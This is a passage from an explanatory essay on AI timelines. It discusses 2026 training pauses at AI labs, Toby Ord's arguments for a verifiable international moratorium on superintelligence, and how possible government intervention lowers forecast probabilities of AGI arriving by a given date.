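AI developers could also choose to stop or slow down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training for a few weeks over safety problems, and OpenAI paused more of its training in September. Pauses this short push a forecast back by weeks or months.

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, ETV Bharat reports. But his own company was speeding up at the time, and President Trump's administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to faster competitors.

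Many opponents of a slowdown argue that the United States should build superintelligence before China can. Ord answers that China would have a strong reason to attack first if it saw this coming, and he thinks the two countries could eventually agree not to build it. Critics usually object that neither country could check on the other. Ord points out that the Americans and Soviets once sawed bombers in half and left them on runways where the other side's spy planes could see them, and that countries could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in a similar way.

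Ord prefers a moratorium, which lasts until people decide to lift it, to a pause that ends automatically. One danger is that companies would keep buying chips during a halt. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power that doubles every six months grows 64-fold in three years, which makes research eight times faster. Work that would have taken 18 months before the halt would then take less than four. A three-year halt would therefore delay the result by less than two years unless it also covered chips.

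A moratorium could also become easier to keep over time. Ord cites the precedent of human cloning, which almost no researcher wants to attempt, even though nobody monitors every laboratory. But cloning never had the backing of an industry earning $100 billion a year. If a ban on superintelligence did last, superintelligence could be a century away even without any technical obstacle.

Most forecasts, including AI Impacts' date for HLMI and Paul Christiano's one in three, leave out the possibility that governments will intervene. Forecasters have good reason to leave it out, because a government deciding whether to intervene needs to know what will happen if it doesn't, and researchers who understand neural networks may be no better than anyone else at predicting treaties. But Ord says that confusing when AI *could* arrive with when it *will* is among the most common mistakes in reading timelines.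 If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035 without interference, and a 20% chance that governments will delay it past then, the overall chance by 2035 is 40%.
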